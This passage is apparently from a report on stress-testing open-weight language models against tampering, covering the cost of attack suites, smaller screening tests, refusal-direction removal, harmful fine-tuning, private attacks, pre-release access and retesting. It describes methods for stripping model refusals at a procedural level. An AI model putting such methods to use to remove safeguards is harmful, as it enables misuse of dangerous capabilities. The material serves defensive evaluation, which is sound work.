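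So smaller organisations can test a small model too, although TamperBench and the unlearning experiment both used computing time from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. If cost rises in proportion to size, TamperBench's protocol would cost around $22,000 for a 70-billion-parameter model, and Hossain and colleagues themselves ran only a reduced search at that scale. Few outsiders could run the full suite on a model with trillions of parameters.

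The developer of an open-weight model can't use limited computing power as an excuse to skip the fine-tuning tests. At TamperBench's batch size and maximum text length, 640 average runs would process at most 7 billion tokens. Casper and colleagues describe pretraining on trillions of tokens, so the fine-tuning would add less than 1% to the training computation. Independent testers, however, need donated computing time or a shared public facility.

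### Smaller tests before the full suite

A tester could cut the number of runs from 360 to 100 by first trying four quite different attacks ten times each, then running 30 more trials of the two that did best.

The choice of attacks matters more than the exact numbers. In the unlearning experiment by Che and colleagues, pruning and harmless fine-tuning behaved much like prompt attacks that do not use gradients, while harmful fine-tuning attacks differed noticeably even from one another. A preliminary test could therefore drop several prompt attacks with little loss, but it should keep more than one kind of harmful fine-tuning.

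This advice may not carry over to other model families. Casper and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know in general which attack settings are redundant. Che and colleagues report that three components explained 96% of the variation among their nine refusal-trained models, but nine models are too few to show that three attacks would be enough for other models.

The tester can also screen modified copies before measuring them fully. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the simulated attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and continues only if at least half succeed. Applied to modified models, and assuming independent results, this rule would pass a copy that complies with 5% of requests only about once in 2,700 tries, and would almost always pass one that complies with 90%. It would reject a copy that complies with 40% more often than not. Such rejections hardly matter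 in a search for the most harmful copy, but they would distort an estimate of how often attacks work.

Preselecting settings can also reduce the amount of testing. For refusal-direction removal, ten preselected edits did better than 20 random ones, which recovered 60% of the full search's success rate on average. But Kuo and colleagues chose the ten by trying all 96 edits on other requests. Preselection therefore saves testing only if a small set of requests is enough to choose the edits or if the same edits work on related models, and they did not establish either.

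If a small test shows that a model is easy to break, the developer can skip the rest of the search for ways around its refusals. If the first 40 runs find no way around them, the tester still has to run the full suite, including repeated runs with the training data in a different order, because a small test cannot support a claim that the model is robust.

### Attacks that the developer has not seen

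Developers can train against any public suite. A defence can then resist the listed attacks without resisting attacks in general, as TAR did when its designers simulated a narrow range of fine-tuning. The suite therefore needs some attacks that developers cannot see beforehand, run by people who do not work for them.

The UK AI Security Institute's private prompt attack, used in the experiment by Che and colleagues, is a workable template. A test suite for an open-weight model would also need private tampering attacks, perhaps fine-tuning on an unusual dataset or editing several layers at once. The outside testers could publish each attack's type, cost and success rate but withhold the details so that they can reuse it on the next model.

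Outside testers need access before release, while the developer can still change the model or withhold it. Casper and colleagues discuss staged deployment, in which a developer gives a small group access first and widens it gradually. One option is to let people fine-tune the model through a hosted service. They suggest that a developer using such a service as a step towards full release would not want to block harmful training data, since the aim is to see how people might misuse the model later. But such a service does not let testers alter activations or edit weights directly. For those tests, they need the weights themselves, under a confidentiality agreement and on secure machines.

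A lack of legal protection is another obstacle to outside testing. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take action against researchers who test safeguards in good faith. Some put up legal or technical barriers to this testing. The METR review of gpt-oss also shows how a short deadline and the developer's right to approve publication can limit outside scrutiny.

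### Whether the suite helps attackers

A program that runs and tunes every attack, then keeps the most harmful copy of the model, is close to what an attacker would want. The people who build these toolkits mostly answer that openness helps defenders more than attackers. Dombrowski and colleagues credit AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image classifiers, with spurring progress on robustness, and they hope their toolkit will do the same for open-weight safeguards.

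This argument is good in the case of refusal removal, because attackers can already get free programs and ready-made modified models. Defenders gain more, because using the suite requires them to try well-known attacks they might otherwise leave out.

The argument is weaker for the last layer. Training a model to be better at biology or hacking can give an attacker something not already on Hugging Face, and so can the data and settings that worked best. It would be reasonable to publish the code for removing refusals and the complete results, but withhold the most harmful copies of the model, the data for capability training and any new attack that works unusually well. Qualified outsiders could inspect the withheld material under controlled access. Withholding it makes the results harder to reproduce, but the curve can be published without giving everyone the means to reproduce its most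 dangerous point.

### Retesting after release

Developers usually change or withdraw a hosted model within a few years, but a downloaded copy stays the same while attacks improve. For example, anyone who had kept a copy of Llama 2 from 2023 could try refusal-direction removal on it a year later. A cost curve therefore needs a date, because each new attack on the same weights can only raise the curve or leave it unchanged, and cheaper computing shifts it towards lower budgets.

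Casper and colleagues point to evidence that a little fine-tuning and more rounds of reasoning can take a model well beyond its advertised abilities, though they consider this poorly understood for open-weight models. Better search tools or software for running agents could also increase dangerous capabilities without any change to the weights. It would be sensible to retest a widely used model whenever researchers publish a new kind of attack or these tools improve markedly, and otherwise at fixed intervals.

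Retesting a model against a new attack takes much less work than the original test. If the attack belongs to one layer, 40 trials would bring the curve up to date, with a few more for combinations. Nobody can test every model this way, and Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face already struggle to identify models that break their rules. Testers should start with the most downloaded models and the modified copies people actually use.

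The tester also has to make sure that any change in results comes from the attack and not from the software. Some chat formats insert the current date, so the same test can give the model a different input a year later. Processing requests in batches can also change the answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, batched answers matched one-at-a-time answers only 19% of the time with the usual software, compared with 71% with the *AdversariaLLM* toolkit. The toolkit also stores the exact tokens or embeddings it sent to the model at every step, which makes such differences easier to find. Results can still vary slightly between types of processor, so the tester should rerun a few of the original attacks alongside the new one.

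A developer cannot recall released weights after a bad result, but the result can still alert companies that have built products on the model and show hosting sites which modified copies deserve attention. It also gives the developer a more accurate baseline for the next release, because the accuracy of a marginal-risk comparison with an old model depends on the latest attack on that model.
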